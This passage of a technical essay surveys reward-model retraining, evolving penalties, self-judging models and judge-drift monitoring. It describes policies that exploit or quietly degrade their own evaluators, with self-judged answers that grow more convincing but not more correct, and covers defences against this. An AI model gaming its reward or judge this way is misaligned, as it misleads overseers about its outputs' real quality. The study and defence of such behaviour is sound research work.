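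Suppose a reward model correctly scores a safe answer at 0.60 but scores a bold answer at 0.50 when it is worth 0.80. A policy trained hard on these scores gives only the safe answer. The next round's labels cover only that answer and match its score, so retraining leaves the reward model unchanged. The reward model has zero error on the policy's outputs, but those outputs are worth 0.20 less than they could be. A KL penalty or a restart from the original policy helps because the policy then still gives the bold answer occasionally, and a label can correct its score.

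The theory also defines a performatively optimal reward model, which has the lowest error on the answers that it brings about. This is a worse goal for a developer, because it ranks a reward model that leads to answers that are easy to judge above one that leads to better answers that are hard to judge. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimise for this goal, because it takes the current answers as given and fits the reward model to their labels. A system might optimise for it if it trained the reward model through its effect on the policy.

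Retraining also may not converge. The theorem that guarantees convergence requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this condition generally fails in reinforcement learning, where a slight change in scores can change which answer ranks highest.

### Updating the evaluator during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the reward during a training round rather than at the end of it. At intervals, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the fixed reward model alone kept raising the reward score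 but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already found.

Each update to this evaluator lowers the reward for something the policy has started to do, whereas an evaluator that adapts to the policy moves in the opposite direction. This evaluator works only for faults that the language model can recognise, and Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots.

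### One model as policy and judge

The risk of shared blind spots is greatest when the same model writes the answers and judges them. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4's policy also serves as its own reward model and that Kimi K2 learns partly from its own critiques. They add that neither developer says whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school-level maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, its acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Accuracy was artificially low because the required answer format suppressed reasoning. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84 percent before training, and its acceptance rate exceeded its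 accuracy by only 9 points after training.

The most effective safeguard was to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. When told only to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. Committing first reduced this to 1.2 percent, and when the researchers used that verdict as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't transfer easily to essays or advice.

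*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) distinguishes a policy that exploits its judge from one that also changes it. The paper studies image generators that can both draw a picture and judge whether it matches the prompt. Training adjusted small add-on weights, and the paper compares a frozen judge that used only the original weights with a judge that shared the add-on weights. Neither judge was trained directly, so the shared one could change only as a side effect of learning to draw.

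To track the judge itself, they built a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts before training. The first row of the table shows the probability that the judge scored a good image above a bad one. The other rows show the change on two benchmarks that measure how well images match their prompts.

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good image ranked above bad | 0.812 → 0.812 | 0.812 → 0.630 |
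| GenEval | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| DPG-Bench | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |

The judge's score rose in both versions. Most of the loss in quality occurred even with a frozen judge, so that part came from exploitation. Sharing weights made the loss worse. The images still looked normal and varied, but some details did not match the prompt. In one example, a white truck became a van.

Chen and Pan then retrained the previously frozen judge over five rounds on the policy's current images, which the judge labeled itself. Each update briefly improved the judge's agreement with a panel of three outside image-scoring models, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. In Wolf's experiments, where the gold model supplied new labels each time, the evaluator improved from round to round. The systems differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that retraining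 helps because it brings in outside labels.

Their safeguard combines a judge locked after 250 training steps with outside scores for about one image in 16. These are the GenEval results.

| Reward | GenEval |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.495 |
| Locked judge alone | 0.449 |
| Locked judge, panel scores 1 image in 16 | 0.544 |
| Panel scores every image | 0.515 |
| Full method, panel scores about 1 image in 16 | 0.602 |

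The full method also has the judge score noisy versions of each image, and sends the panel the images on which the judge has drifted most. Using the panel for every image, with no self-judging, worked less well than using it for a few. The policy trained this way raised the panel's score far more, so it may have begun to exploit the panel. The panel also rewards attractiveness, which GenEval doesn't measure.

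### Rescoring old and new outputs

The on-policy error can fall because the policy shifts toward answers that the judge already assessed well, as in the 90/10 example, or because the judge changes. A changed judge may be better in general or only on the current policy's answers. To distinguish these cases, a developer can keep the old judge and a varied set of old answers, then use both judges to score the old answers and the current policy's answers. The table shows invented errors for three cases in which the on-policy error falls from 0.16 to 0.05.

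| Judge and answers | Answers moved | Judge specialised | Judge improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, old answers | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Old judge, new answers | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| New judge, old answers | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| New judge, new answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On-policy monitoring measures only the first and last rows, which are identical in all three cases. The second row shows whether the answers changed, and the third shows whether the judge became more or less accurate elsewhere. Real training can combine the three cases, and answer quality still needs to be measured separately.

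The studies above contain parts of this test. Chen and Pan's shared judge got worse at ranking a fixed set of images. Their frozen judge could not change, but its correlation with the panel on the policy's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18, so the policy had begun producing images that this judge ranked less reliably. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the original judge accepted 65 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89 percent afterwards, on a sample of 128 problems. Since that judge was frozen, the wrong answers must have become more convincing to it. Wolf and colleagues measured discrepancy on the current policy's answers, so their results don't show whether the reward models trained on the latest labels had become less accurate on older answers.

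*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the fixed set into a continuous alarm for companies that monitor a product with a language-model judge. The current judge regularly rescores a set of items with fixed human labels. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so a shift in the judge's average difference from the labels must come from the judge. A second alarm tracks the scores of new outputs. If only the second alarm sounds, the method attributes the change to the product. If the fixed-set alarm sounds first, or soon enough after the second, the method attributes the change to the judge.

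Li tested this on two real changes. When the judge was updated to a new model version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, it was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. Li's method uses a statistical test that stays valid however often one checks it. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams where nothing had changed.

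Joint training is harder to monitor because the policy and the judge change together. When both alarms go off close together, Li's rule attributes the whole problem to the judge, even if the policy contributed. The rule also tracks an average signed difference, so a judge that became harsher on half of the items and more lenient by the same amount on the rest would not trigger an alarm. Scoring both sets of answers with both judges and averaging the absolute errors avoids these problems but requires more labels.

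The fixed set also needs variety. Before calibration, answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated above 90 percent were right 87 percent of the time in mathematics but only 74 percent in programming. A set of only maths problems would not have revealed this weakness. The set must also include old answers that the policy no longer gives, since a specialised judge is most likely to have lost accuracy on those. The whole set has to stay out of the judge's training data, or the judge can improve its score by memorising the labels.
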